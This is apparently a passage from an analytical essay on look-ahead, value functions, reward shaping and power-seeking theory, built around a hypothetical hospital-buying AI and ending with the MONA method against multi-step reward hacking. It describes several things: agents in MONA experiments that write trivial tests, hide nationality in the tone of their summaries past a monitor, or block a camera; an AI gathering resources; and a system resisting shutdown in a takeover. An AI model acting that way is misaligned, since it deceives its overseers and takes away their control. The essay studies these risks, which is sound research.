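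Control engineers call such systems non-minimum-phase. *On the Computational Consequences of Cost Function Design in Nonlinear Optimal Control* (Westenbroek, Siththaranjan and colleagues, 2022) showed that receding-horizon control cannot stabilise some of them unless it looks ahead a certain minimum distance, however the designer balances accuracy against effort. Penalising effort less, so that the controller moves faster towards its target, only increases the look-ahead these systems require. In better-behaved systems, it shortens the required look-ahead and can make it as short as the designer likes. Simulations with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error, showed a similar difference between the two kinds of system.

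This is compatible with Yu and colleagues' result, even though a stabilisable linear system can behave like the broom, because the two controllers treat the period after the look-ahead differently. Westenbroek and colleagues' controller leaves out everything after the last predicted step, while Yu and colleagues' controller adds an estimate of all the cost that would follow from the predicted final state, assuming no further disturbances. If that estimate is correct, a controller can balance the broom without predicting any disturbances.

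### Foresight stored in advance

That estimate is a value function. Reinforcement learning defines it through the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. If s is the present situation and a an action, then

Q*(s, a) = E[ R + γ max Q*(s′, a′) ]

R is the immediate reward, s′ the situation that follows, and a′ any action available there. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Q*(s, a) is the total reward a system can expect if it takes action a now and acts as well as possible afterwards. Each action's value includes the best value available one step later, which includes the best value one step after that, and so on to the end of the task.

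A system with a correct Q* can take the action with the highest value in each situation and do as well as a system that calculated the whole future. Similarly, if signs at every junction give the true remaining time to the destination by each road, a driver can follow the quickest route by always taking the road with the shortest time, without a map or any planning beyond the next turning. If the system stores only the value of each situation, and not of each action, it also has to look one step ahead to predict which situation each action leads to.

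The stored values don't have to be exact, as long as the best action has the highest one. If the best action is worth ten points more than the next best, errors of up to five points in each estimate cannot reverse their order. The estimates need to be most accurate when two actions have nearly the same value, but a mistake there does little harm if the system can recover from it.

Look-ahead and stored values can replace each other. According to Westenbroek and colleagues, working through the Bellman equation k times in advance, starting with values of zero, produces exactly the same controller as predicting k steps ahead while running. Shi, Tsiamis and De Schutter (2023), in *Suboptimality analysis of receding horizon quadratic control with unknown linear systems*, studied how far a controller should look ahead when its model and its stored values are both imperfect. In many cases the best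 look-ahead was either a single step or as long as possible, depending on whether the model or the stored values were less accurate. Where a long look-ahead was better, a moderate one was often nearly as good, provided it exceeded roughly the number of steps needed to steer the system into any chosen state.

People can also give a system foresight through its rewards. In reward shaping, a designer adds rewards along the way to guide a learner towards a distant goal. This can easily go wrong. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describes a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles around the starting point.

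In Klassen's simplified version of the problem, each move loses 1 point, reaching the goal earns 100, and the designer adds 3 points for every move towards the goal. A move forward therefore earns a net 2 points and a move back loses 1, so a rider who goes forward and back gains 1 point per round trip. Given enough time, repeating the trip earns more than reaching the goal.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to prevent this. The designer gives every situation a number Φ, called its potential, and for each move adds the reward

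F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

With γ equal to 1, a move towards the goal now adds 3 points and a move away subtracts 3, so riding in a loop adds nothing overall. Shaping of this form never changes which policies are optimal. The proof is that subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of the Bellman equation gives the Bellman equation for the task with the extra rewards. Every action available in situation s is then worth exactly Φ(s) less than before, so the best action stays the same. Ng and colleagues also showed that, without further assumptions about the task, no other form of extra reward is guaranteed to leave the optimal policies unchanged.

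Suppose the designer knew the true value of every situation and used it as the potential. In every situation, the best action would then earn an average immediate reward of zero, and any other action would earn less. A learner could find the best way to a goal thousands of steps away by looking only at its next reward, because that reward would already account for each action's later consequences. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner given these extra rewards makes the same updates as one that receives none but starts with the potential as its estimate of value. Rewards at every step can thus contain the same information as a stored value function.

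Designers seldom know the true values, but a rough estimate can be useful. In one of Ng and colleagues' test tasks, which Klassen describes, an agent had to collect four flags in a grid in the right order before going to the goal. The potential depended on how many flags the agent had collected and roughly how many steps a direct trip to the goal would take. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* notes that most successful applications of reinforcement learning to robots have instead used direct bonuses that lack the guarantee, so an agent may learn to collect the bonuses at the expense of the task.

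### Values for situations that have never occurred

A neural network that has learned a value function from experience estimates the value of a new situation from similar earlier ones. This works as long as the features that made earlier situations valuable still do so, and errors are likely where they don't.

Chess is one example. Stockfish, the strongest conventional chess program, searches many moves deep and then estimates who is ahead. The forum post *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* shows that it misjudges "fortresses", positions in which one player has extra pieces but cannot break through the other's defences. A beginner can see that such a game will be drawn, but Stockfish estimates that the side with more pieces is winning until its search reaches the point where the rules declare a draw. According to the post, Leela Chess Zero, which is built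 around a neural network, does no better on these positions.

A commenter explained that the weakness had lasted because Stockfish's developers test every change by having versions of the program play each other, and code that detects fortresses had not won enough games to justify the added complexity. Any system that people improve by measuring its average results can keep an error indefinitely if the error rarely affects those results. Yet Stockfish's rating of about 3,700 is more than 800 points above the highest any human has reached. The post concludes that an AI system could likewise have obvious blind spots and still win a contest for control of the future.

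That conclusion holds if the blind spots seldom matter in the contest, as fortresses seldom matter in chess. But nobody has tested an AI system on complete takeovers the way Stockfish's developers have tested their engine on an enormous number of complete games. The hospital buyer's value estimates, like the rules learned from ordering bandages, might fail once ministries began to resist it. A system that has learned from human writing might have absorbed useful estimates from accounts of companies and governments in comparable struggles, but without such estimates it would need foresight.

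### How far ahead learning systems need to look

This leaves open how a system that starts with no knowledge could acquire good value estimates. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan studied this question in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023), using 155 environments from popular benchmarks: 67 based on Atari games, 55 levels of other video games and 33 small grid worlds. The environments were deterministic, so the same action in the same state always had the same result. For each environment, the researchers tabulated every state and transition, with more than 100 million states in some cases. They could then calculate the best policy exactly and compare simpler policies with it.

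The simplest method rated each available action by the average score the player would get by taking it and then moving randomly until the end of the game. It chose the action with the highest average and repeated the procedure in the next state. This was optimal in 104 of the 155 environments, about two-thirds. PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, found an optimal policy within five million steps in 80 of those 104 environments, but in only 15 of the other 51.

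Random play can be informative because a good position is often good even for a clumsy player. In chess, an extra queen increases the chance of winning even if both sides move at random. Averaging the results of random games therefore shows that the extra queen is an advantage, even though neither side plays well.

Where random play alone is misleading, a few steps of exhaustive look-ahead before it may be enough. Laidlaw and colleagues combined the number of these steps, k, with the number of random games, m, that a learner has to play out for each option before the estimates are reliable. If there are A possible actions at each step, the effective horizon is the lowest value, over all choices of k, of

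H = k + log_A m

A simple algorithm can then learn an optimal policy from about T²A^H steps of experience, where T is the length of the game. In the worst case, learning takes about T·A^T/2 steps. The first fifty steps of the Atari game Freeway have an effective horizon of at most 10.2. The worst-case formula gives about 10^25 steps for that game, but PPO and DQN, another standard algorithm, each solved it in fewer than 1.5 million. Across the benchmarks, the effective horizon predicted with 86% accuracy whether each of these algorithms would succeed.

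*The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) then added chance to the same environments. At each step, the game had a 25% chance of repeating the player's previous action. In more than half of the environments, choosing actions by their value under random play still earned at least 95% of the best possible score. The earlier algorithm learned a fixed sequence of actions, an open-loop plan, and solved only 26 of the 155 environments once chance could upset the sequence. A new version, SQIRL, responded to its current state and looked at most five steps ahead before relying on random play. It solved 69 environments, compared with 76 for DQN and 96 for PPO, and none that both DQN and PPO failed to solve.

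These results suggest that much of what reinforcement learning achieved on such benchmarks required very little look-ahead. It is less clear how far the results apply elsewhere, because the tabulated games lasted 10 to 200 steps and the learner could restart them any number of times. Researchers also tend to keep benchmarks on which their algorithms make some progress, so the proportion of real tasks with a short effective horizon may be lower than two-thirds.

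As with the chess network described earlier, the reward horizon was still the whole game, because the random games ran to the end and the estimates counted every reward. Estimates that stopped after ten steps would have missed any later rewards.

### Twenty choices and one reward

Suppose a safe has twenty switches, each either up or down, and only one combination opens it. There are 2^20, or 1,048,576, combinations, so a random attempt has about a one in a million chance of working. But if a light comes on whenever a switch is in the correct position, anyone can open the safe in at most forty tries, two per switch.

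No search method can make up for the missing lights. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that for any learning algorithm, there is a task of this kind in which it must try about half of all possible sequences, here about 524,000, to have an even chance of finding the right one. The same limit applies to a system that plans but knows nothing about the safe. Planning helps here only if the system already knows how the safe works, because it can then try the combinations in simulation and open the real safe on its first attempt.

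Delaying a reward until the end does little harm by itself, though people often blame the delay. Suppose the safe has no lights but displays the number of correct switches after each attempt. You could start with every switch down, read the total, and then flip one switch at a time, keeping each change that raises the total. This takes at most twenty-one attempts. Similarly, in Laidlaw and colleagues' examples, the effective horizon is about as long as the task if only one exact sequence earns anything, but it stays short if every correct action earns something, even if all the rewards arrive at the end.

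Learning therefore becomes hard when partial success earns nothing. *Random Policy Enables In-Context Reinforcement Learning within Trust Horizons* (2024) describes a method that uses random play to produce training examples for grid worlds where only the goal earns a reward. From a starting square, the method tries each action, follows it with random moves for a limited number of steps, and records the best action as a training example. If no attempt earns a high enough return, it discards the square and picks another, so its examples come only from squares where random moves can find the goal within the step limit.

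Preparation that lowers reward at first is harder still, because the immediate reward favors skipping it. Suppose a system loses 1 point for each of five preparatory steps and gains 20 points if it completes all five. It can skip any step without losing a point, but then it never receives the 20 points. Completing all five steps yields a net gain of 15 points, yet a system that looks only at its next reward would never take the first one.

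A system that uses the values of random play would take the first step. After that step, random choices complete the other four with a probability of one in sixteen, so the 20 points are worth 1.25 on average, slightly more than the system loses by taking the step. The expected loss from later random steps is the same whether or not the system takes the first one, so it cancels out. If the job has six steps instead, the chance falls to one in thirty-two and the average value to 0.625. The system then never starts, although completing the job would earn a net 14 points. It would start only if it looked at least four steps ahead before relying on random play.

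Each additional step halves the chance of finishing by accident, so the final reward has to double to compensate. For a job with twenty preparatory steps, it would have to be more than 524,288 times the penalty for one step. Repeated trials make this worse when the system learns from immediate reward, because each time it takes the first step, is penalized and stops, it becomes less likely to take that step again.

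Better first guesses can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed. A system with an 80% chance of setting each of the twenty switches correctly opens the safe about once in 87 attempts, and at 90% it succeeds about once in eight. In 82 of their environments, Laidlaw and colleagues started PPO from a policy that had learned from human play or from a similar environment, and the effective horizon predicted how much this sped up or slowed down learning. Language models start with a great deal of knowledge from human writing, so the million attempts of blind search are the wrong estimate for them. The right estimate depends on how well they guess steps that no one has yet rewarded.

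Adding rewards along the way is another remedy, but its effect is harder to predict. Laidlaw and colleagues made 77 versions of the 33 grid worlds, each with shaped rewards, and compared the predicted change in learning time with the actual change. The correlations were only moderate, at 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. For DQN, an older measure that ignored all rewards beyond a fixed window had a correlation of 0.70.

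Whether a short look ahead is enough for takeover depends on how much of the necessary preparation goes unrewarded until the end. The profit-maximising planner's months of faultless work would be rewarded throughout, because the owners reward good work whatever the reason for it. Keeping a large reserve of computing power idle until the day of the takeover would create a gap in rewards, since it would cost money every day and bring no return until then. A system that learned only from the results of its daily work would therefore put the reserve to use. The same system could still gain a great deal of power through steps that were each rewarded immediately, because power is useful for many things along the way.

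People could also cross a gap on the system's behalf. Connecting the hospital buyer to a railway's stores might take two years of expensive work before any order arrived sooner. The buyer would never begin such a project, because every month of it would look like a loss. A sales manager at the company that makes the buyer might well begin it, after forecasting the revenue from a railway contract. Once the connection was finished, each small step would again bring the buyer a gain. The sales manager would have supplied the two years of foresight that the expansion required, and that foresight would have been only about sales.

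## Resources and influence as a signal to follow at each step

A system can pursue something that is useful for many purposes without having chosen one. People save money for years with no particular purchase in mind, which is sensible because most things they might later want will cost money. An AI system could perhaps treat computing time, permissions and influence in the same way, counting any increase as progress. It would then have a signal to follow at every step, even during long stretches when its task gave no reward. This rule could replace a plan only if it picked out the right steps and the system could then use the resources it had gathered.

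### Power as an average over goals

Instrumental convergence is the idea that certain intermediate goals help with a very wide range of final goals. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, names Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom as its most prominent advocates. The usual examples are staying in existence, acquiring resources and information, and keeping options open. Someone who didn't know a system's final goal could still guess that it would avoid destruction, since a destroyed system can't pursue any goal. Tarsney points out that many of these intermediate goals are forms of power.

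Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave the idea a mathematical form. They consider many reward functions, each of which assigns a reward to every possible state. For each one, they ask how well a system that starts in state s could do if it acted optimally. The average is the state's POWER, which they write in capitals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[ V*(s, γ) − R(s) ]

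Here γ is the discount factor from the Bellman equation, V* is the highest total reward the system can expect from s onwards, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and E is the average over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for already being in s, which the system can no longer influence. The factor in front turns the total into a reward per step, so it doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

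Suppose a delivery robot in a corridor can either switch itself off for good or go to Ward A. From there it can move freely between Ward A and Ward B, or stay in either, but it can't return to the corridor. If every state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, the off state has a POWER of 1/2, because the robot can only receive that state's reward. Ward A has a POWER of 2/3, because the robot can stay in whichever ward has the higher reward, and the larger of two such random numbers averages 2/3. If the robot can choose among n states to stay in, POWER is n/(n + 1).

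These figures depend on the reward functions that go into the average. If all of them rewarded being off, the off state would have the most POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore use a symmetry argument. They take any reward function and consider every way of reassigning its rewards to different states. If the rewards per step are 1, 2 and 3, there are six ways to assign them to the robot's three destinations:

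| Off | Ward A | Ward B | Best choice if γ is below 1/2 | Best choice if γ is above 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Switch off | Switch off |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Switch off | Switch off |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Keep running | Keep running |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Keep running | Keep running |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Keep running | Keep running |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Switch off | Keep running |

Swapping the rewards of the off state and Ward A turns every assignment that favours switching off into one that favours running. So whatever rewards we start with, assignments that favour switching off can never outnumber those that favour running. Turner and colleagues mean this when they say that "most" reward functions favour keeping options open. They are counting reassignments of rewards, and this count doesn't show which reward function a developer is likely to choose.

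The imbalance can be much larger. If a very patient robot had 1,000 places to settle in besides the off state, all with different rewards, switching off would be best in only one of every 1,001 ways of assigning those rewards. Turner and colleagues give the example of the video game Pac-Man with the same rules of movement but an arbitrary reward function instead of the usual scoring. For most such functions, a player who maximises average reward avoids the ghosts, because being caught leads to a single final state, while staying alive keeps thousands of others within reach.

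### Near options and lasting options

In the last row of the table, the robot has to accept a low reward in Ward A before it can reach the best state, so the right choice depends on γ. A reward ten steps away counts about a thousandth as much as the same reward now if γ is 0.5, and about 90% as much if γ is 0.99.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) shows that γ also affects which states have the most POWER. If γ is close to 0, these are the states from which the system could enter the most states on its next step. If γ is close to 1, the number of lasting options matters more.

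The two can conflict. Suppose the hospital buyer must choose between two supply contracts without knowing what the hospitals will need. An exclusive contract offers nine product ranges for the first month, after which the supplier delivers one standard range for ever. An open contract offers three ranges, and the buyer can keep whichever it picks. If each month is one step and the value of each range is an independent random number between 0 and 1, Turner's formulas give

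POWER (exclusive contract) = (1 − γ) · 9/10 + γ · 1/2

POWER (open contract) = 3/4

| γ | Exclusive contract | Open contract |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| 0.375 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| 0.99 | 0.504 | 0.75 |

A buyer that counted only next month's options would sign the exclusive contract. From the second month on, it could expect a third less value than under the open contract.

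A system that simply followed POWER with γ close to 1 would hardly ever register a gain. Turner proves that when γ equals 1, a system can't expect any action to increase its POWER, because its POWER already includes everything it could obtain later. If the buyer could get a higher spending limit whenever it asked, its POWER would include that limit before it asked. Turner and colleagues prove a related result: if rewards lie between 0 and 1, two states that can reach each other in one step differ in POWER by at most 1 − γ, which is 0.01 when γ is 0.99. POWER with a high γ is therefore mainly useful for avoiding losses. With a low γ, POWER can rise with each new acquisition, but it leaves out losses that come later.

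No real system could calculate either version exactly in a complicated environment, because that would require finding the best way to achieve a huge number of goals. It would have to use a substitute, such as its budget, its hours of computing time or the number of systems it can access. The hospital buyer has in effect learned such a substitute from its past rewards. The substitute works well for resources that last and leave earlier options open, such as a spending limit that the buyer need not use. It fails for deals like the exclusive contract, unless experience with many contracts has given the buyer a value function that accounts for the later drawbacks.

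Developers could also penalize changes in power. Turner's method, attainable utility preservation, reduces the reward for each action according to how much the action changes the system's ability to achieve a set of other goals, compared with doing nothing. The method made agents more careful to preserve options in small grid worlds and in larger environments based on Conway's Game of Life, a simulation of cells that live and die by simple rules.

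But the comparison with doing nothing starts over at every step. Suppose each of the buyer's fifty changes earns it 0.05 in reward and raises its average ability to achieve other goals by 0.02. If the penalty equals the change in ability, every step is worth taking, and the total increase in ability is 1, fifty times the increase from a single step. A penalty three times as large would stop the buyer at the first request, but it would also block improvements that the managers wanted.

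### How much the theorems establish

Turner and colleagues' theorems apply to optimal policies in environments with a finite number of states that the agent can fully observe. Trained systems are rarely optimal and often see only part of their surroundings. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this and say they have not proved that superintelligent AI would seek power.

Turner replies in the thesis that a tendency towards power doesn't require optimal decisions. He extends the argument to "retargetable" procedures, roughly those that can be redirected from one outcome to another by changing their parameters, and says that useful training processes are often retargetable. The robot example shows why the tendency can survive mistakes. Suppose the robot makes the best choice only 80% of the time. With γ above 1/2, it keeps running 80% of the time in four of the six assignments and 20% of the time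 in the other two. On average it keeps running 60% of the time, compared with 67% for a perfect robot, so the tendency is weaker but still present.

A deeper problem with counting reward functions is that developers don't pick them at random. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) imagines choosing between helping an old lady cross the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the two values would make him a robber, but this doesn't mean that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list increases the number of permutations that favour crime without making him any more likely to commit it. Turner and colleagues partly concede this, saying that developers usually try to specify a good reward function and that some permutations may be more likely than others.

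I think Thorstad is right that we can learn little about a particular trained system from the count. But the case of the hospital buyer doesn't depend on the count, because we know the buyer's task and can see that more computing time makes orders arrive sooner. We still need to find out whether the same holds for many other tasks that people give to AI systems, and we can investigate that task by task without imagining random goals.

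A system might also face options that it can't rank by power. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations correctly predicts which of any two situations an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets an agent rule out any single outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of any single outcome to 25% and leaves the others at about 8% each.

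An agent that is happy with every outcome but one should take the first option, which guarantees success, whereas the second succeeds only 92% of the time. An agent that wants exactly one outcome should take the second, which gives it a 25% chance of success instead of 11%. So no single ranking of the two options by power predicts what both agents will do.

Tarsney answers that the difficulty matters less when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Most goals would make such power attractive, unless the alternative was already very good or the attempt required great sacrifices. He thinks instrumental convergence may predict relatively little in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful individuals can't hope for anything of the kind.

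The ranking also works when an agent can gain power without giving anything up. Tarsney shows that an agent with almost any goal will choose one situation over another if it offers everything the other does and somewhat more in every direction. He suggests that money, energy and computing power come close to this, though he warns that the comparison is idealised. A higher spending limit also comes close, because the buyer can still do everything it could do before. But if the buyer would lose the managers' trust by getting more computing power, it must weigh one kind of power against another. A rule to gain more power can't settle this. The buyer would need to know what it wanted the power for, or at least have learned from similar cases which kind had served it better.

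### From keeping options to taking resources

The theorems deal much more with keeping options open and avoiding shutdown than with collecting resources. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Thorstad objects that they offer no extended argument for this. He also reports an argument by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow that disempowering humans might reduce an AI system's options, since it would leave the system fewer agents to interact with.

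Thorstad's "Dreamland" example challenges the counting method. In it, a designer replaces the single off state with a large network of states that the system can never leave and in which it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If the network is large enough, the symmetry argument implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Developers could then remove the danger by telling their systems about Dreamland. If we reply that a sophisticated system would see that these states are much the same, then the number of states was never a good reason to expect it to avoid shutdown.

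I think the best reply is to stop counting states and look at what the resources do. The hospital buyer has no reason to enter Dreamland, however many states it has, because entering it would not get any bandages delivered. More computing time does help with deliveries. This supports the claim about accumulation for one kind of task, which is a narrower conclusion than the general conjecture.

Thorstad also argues that an agent may not pursue power even if power would help it, let alone pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. He expects capable AI systems to have similar scruples. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer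 quickly. When he then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research, it refused on moral grounds.

A model's answer in a conversation is weak evidence of what it would do with real authority. Even if its scruples are genuine, they can restrain it only when it recognises that an action is harmful. The hospital buyer's thirty-seventh request for a higher limit looks like a way to get bandages delivered on time, and a buyer that doesn't predict where its requests are leading has no reason to object. Thorstad's argument therefore works better against a planned takeover, in which the system has to consider the harm and accept it. Developers might instead train a system to turn down extra authority by habit, which would require no prediction.

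### Holding resources and being able to use them

A system can have resources without knowing how to use them. Turner and colleagues note that some choice of ticket would win you the lottery, but it seems wrong to say you have the power to win it. They describe an agent with an astronomically large number of possible actions, half leading to a left state and half to a right state. From the left state, half the actions lead to one final state and half to another. From the right state, one action leads to a third final state, one to a fourth, and all the rest to a fifth.

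If rewards are again random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent that knows nothing about this world and acts at random can expect a reward of 1/2. After exploring enough to find three of the final states, it can expect 3/4. If it also learned of the two rare actions, it could expect 5/6. The agent's position is the same in all three cases, and only its knowledge of what to do differs.

Knowledge also determines which resources are worth having. The right-hand state gives more power to an agent that knows everything (3/4, compared with 2/3 on the left), but less to one that has only explored (1/2, compared with 2/3). Similarly, the hospital buyer might control a billion pounds but know only how to turn it into medical supplies, while a human politician could get far more influence from the same budget.

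Using power eventually means giving some of it up. Turner compares a policy that gains POWER and then uses it for a particular outcome to a consumer who earns money in order to spend it. A rule to increase resources at every step doesn't specify when to stop saving. If a system judged its progress by its bank balance, it would refuse to spend half its money to protect the other half. The buyer does better because it earns reward for spending well, but it has learned only which spending makes deliveries arrive sooner.

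Control also depends on what other people are willing to do. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, each willing to accept whatever toppings any of the others suggests. By his definition, each of them has absolute power over the pizza, even though no one has taken power from anyone else. Each would lose that power as soon as the others insisted on their own choice. The hospital buyer's early authority is similar because it lasts only while the managers go along with it. It would amount to a takeover only if it continued after the managers changed their minds.

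This could happen without the buyer using its resources to bring it about, once switching off the buyer would stop the trains. Turner's thesis opens with a similar scenario, in which thousands of narrow AI systems compete for people's attention and money, become difficult or impossible to remove, and leave humanity without effective control of its future. In his second scenario, agents that plan collude to take power. He says that both scenarios are too specific to be likely in detail. In the first, humanity can lose control without any system foreseeing it, as long as each system keeps winning customers.

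Foresight becomes more important if people try to switch the system off even though doing so would stop the trains. To keep control, the system would have to use its money, access and influence against people trying to take them away. It might have only one chance, and the steps that prepared it for this contest might have gained it nothing beforehand, as in the safe with no lights. This supports Carlsmith's expectation that a system which drifted into power would have to aim directly at takeover at some point.

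An AI system would need more foresight the more the contest differed from its ordinary work. A system that handles purchasing for a country would already have argued over contracts, appealed against refusals and found ways around unreliable suppliers. If it had spent years winning over reluctant hospital managers, it would have had plenty of practice for dealing with a reluctant minister, but none for dealing with engineers the minister had sent to disconnect it.

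## How far the reward reaches and what training then produces

A system learns a strategy by trial and error only if training credits the early steps with the later result. Suppose the hospital buyer pays a supplier to reserve stock. Two days later it places an order, which arrives early because of the reservation. If training credits each action only with that day's reward, the reservation counts only as an expense, and the buyer learns to skip it. The buyer learns to reserve stock more often if training also counts rewards from the next few days.

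In basic reinforcement learning, training strengthens an action according to its return, which is the sum of the rewards from that action onwards. If r(t) is the reward at step t and γ is the discount factor, the return is

G(t) = r(t) + γ r(t+1) + γ² r(t+2) + …

Suppose the reservation costs 1 point, the paperwork earns nothing and the order earns 10.

| How training counts rewards | Credit for reserving | Credit for paperwork | Credit for ordering |
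|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate reward only (γ = 0) | −1 | 0 | 10 |
| Each step of delay halves a reward (γ = 0.5) | 1.5 | 5 | 10 |
| All later rewards count in full (γ = 1) | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| One reward of 9 at the end, counted in full | 9 | 9 | 9 |

If the order would have earned only 4 points without the reservation, reserving stock is worthwhile once γ exceeds about 0.41. With a single reward at the end, the paperwork gets as much credit as the reservation in any one attempt. The difference emerges over many attempts, because those with a reservation earn 9 points instead of 4.

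Like the chess network described earlier, the buyer doesn't need to look ahead for this, because training compares the results of repeated attempts. But the strategy has to occur during training and increase reward within the span that the return covers.

With language models, the reward usually comes once the response is complete. In older kinds of reinforcement learning, the environment normally ends the episode, for example when a game is over. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out that a language model ends its own episode by producing an end-of-text marker, so the episode's length depends on what the model has learned. Developers can deduct points for overlong responses, but they don't fix the length in advance.

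### Approval in place of results

A return that covers many steps also credits strategies that nobody wanted. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way that the designers would reject if they understood it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call a hack multi-step if it depends on at least two steps that are necessary together but insufficient separately. Their method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, is meant to prevent such hacks even when nobody can detect them. It trains an agent to choose the action a in situation s that maximises

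r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

Here r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's later prospects. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing the action's results. Later rewards don't count, so the agent gains nothing from preparing a hack that would bring reward only later.

The approval works like the stored value estimates described earlier, except that the overseer makes the estimates. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the overseer judges each situation by how well an expert would do from there, the agent will do at least as well as the expert. An agent trained this way can therefore pursue distant goals, as long as the overseer can see why each step helps.

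The method was tested in three environments, each built to contain a multi-step hack. In the first, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash received a programming problem, wrote ten tests for a solution, and then wrote a program to pass them. Another copy of the model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. The first copy could therefore make the programming step easier by writing correct but trivial tests.

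Suppose a thorough set of tests and a trivial set each earn a reward of 0.1 for correctness, and the agent's program then passes 60% of the thorough tests but all of the trivial ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning would credit writing the thorough tests with 0.7 and writing the trivial ones with 1.1. MONA would credit each with 0.1, because the program's score comes a step later.

After about 500 training steps, the agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning was hacking heavily. For a problem about sorting numbers, it wrote ten identical tests, each using an already sorted list, and a program that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. The MONA agent earned less training reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests. Both agents had tried hacks during training, but only ordinary reinforcement learning strengthened them. The researchers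 had told the model to act as a bad programmer because it was otherwise too good at these problems to learn much.

The second environment simulated loan applications. The agent first summarised an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the summary. Farquhar and colleagues arranged the data so that the "correct" answer always matched nationality (Welsh applicants accepted, English ones rejected) but matched the applicant's finances only 70% of the time. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4.

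The agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning exceeded that limit. Its summaries never named a nationality, but they described the same finances more harshly when the applicant was English. When the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, the agent's score fell sharply. The MONA agent stayed at the limit, and the same change did not affect its score.

The experiment shows that training can produce a hidden code between two steps, but it is weaker evidence that the monitor caused the hiding. The monitor, a second model, penalised any mention of nationality, which could explain why the agent hid it in the tone. But in one run the researchers accidentally rewarded such mentions, and the agent still hid nationality in the same way. They think the agent already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training.

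The third environment allowed longer strategies. An agent on a four-by-four grid earned 1 point for each box it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 for each move. The designers wanted it to push in one box, and a camera ended the episode when it saw a box go in. But the agent could use one box to block the camera's view and then push in both. If the intended route takes 6 moves and this hack takes 15, the hack earns 1.85 instead of 0.94, but the immediate reward for the move that blocks the camera is -0.01.

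*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final figures from the original team's released data. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced the hack in 91.5% of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7%. With perfect approval, MONA produced no hacks and the intended behaviour in 99.9% of cases. When the original team started MONA training from an agent that always hacked, the agent stopped hacking, so the method does more than keep an agent from discovering the hack.

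Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent trained on approval won't learn excellent strategies that its overseer can't understand. Their example is a move by AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Expert players first took the move for a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for the AI systems of 2025, whose hacks developers could usually notice and fix. MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take one step, such as writing a program that only lists the expected answers to its tests.

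### How separate steps become a strategy

The loan experiment shows in more detail how two steps came to work together. Farquhar and colleagues gave the agent's summaries to an untrained copy of the model and compared its decisions with the agent's own. Early in ordinary reinforcement learning, the copy did nearly as well as the agent, because a harsh or friendly tone would sway almost any reader. Later the agent developed a better code, which it read more accurately than the copy did. Training gradually turned a tone that was useful immediately into a joint strategy.

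The step-by-step route to power requires this kind of assembly, and here it happened without an advance plan. But it depended on training that passed the reward for the decision back to the summary. When MONA cut that connection, a biased tone in the summary brought no reward, and the code never developed.

The researchers then restored the connection indirectly by basing the approval of each summary on the decision that a fixed copy of the model made after reading it. The hack returned, even though they still trained the agent one step at a time. Training on single steps therefore prevents a multi-step strategy only if the approval for each step does not depend on that step's results. The hospital managers base their approval on results when they raise the buyer's spending limit because the last increase sped up deliveries.

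Independence has a drawback for the managers too, because they would have to decide whether a higher limit was wise before seeing what it did. They could easily refuse changes that would have helped patients. Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of compromises. An overseer could consider how it would finish the task itself, predict how useful the action will be to the agent, consult a panel of forecasters, or run a simulation. At the far end of the range, the overseer waits for the real outcome, and the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning again.

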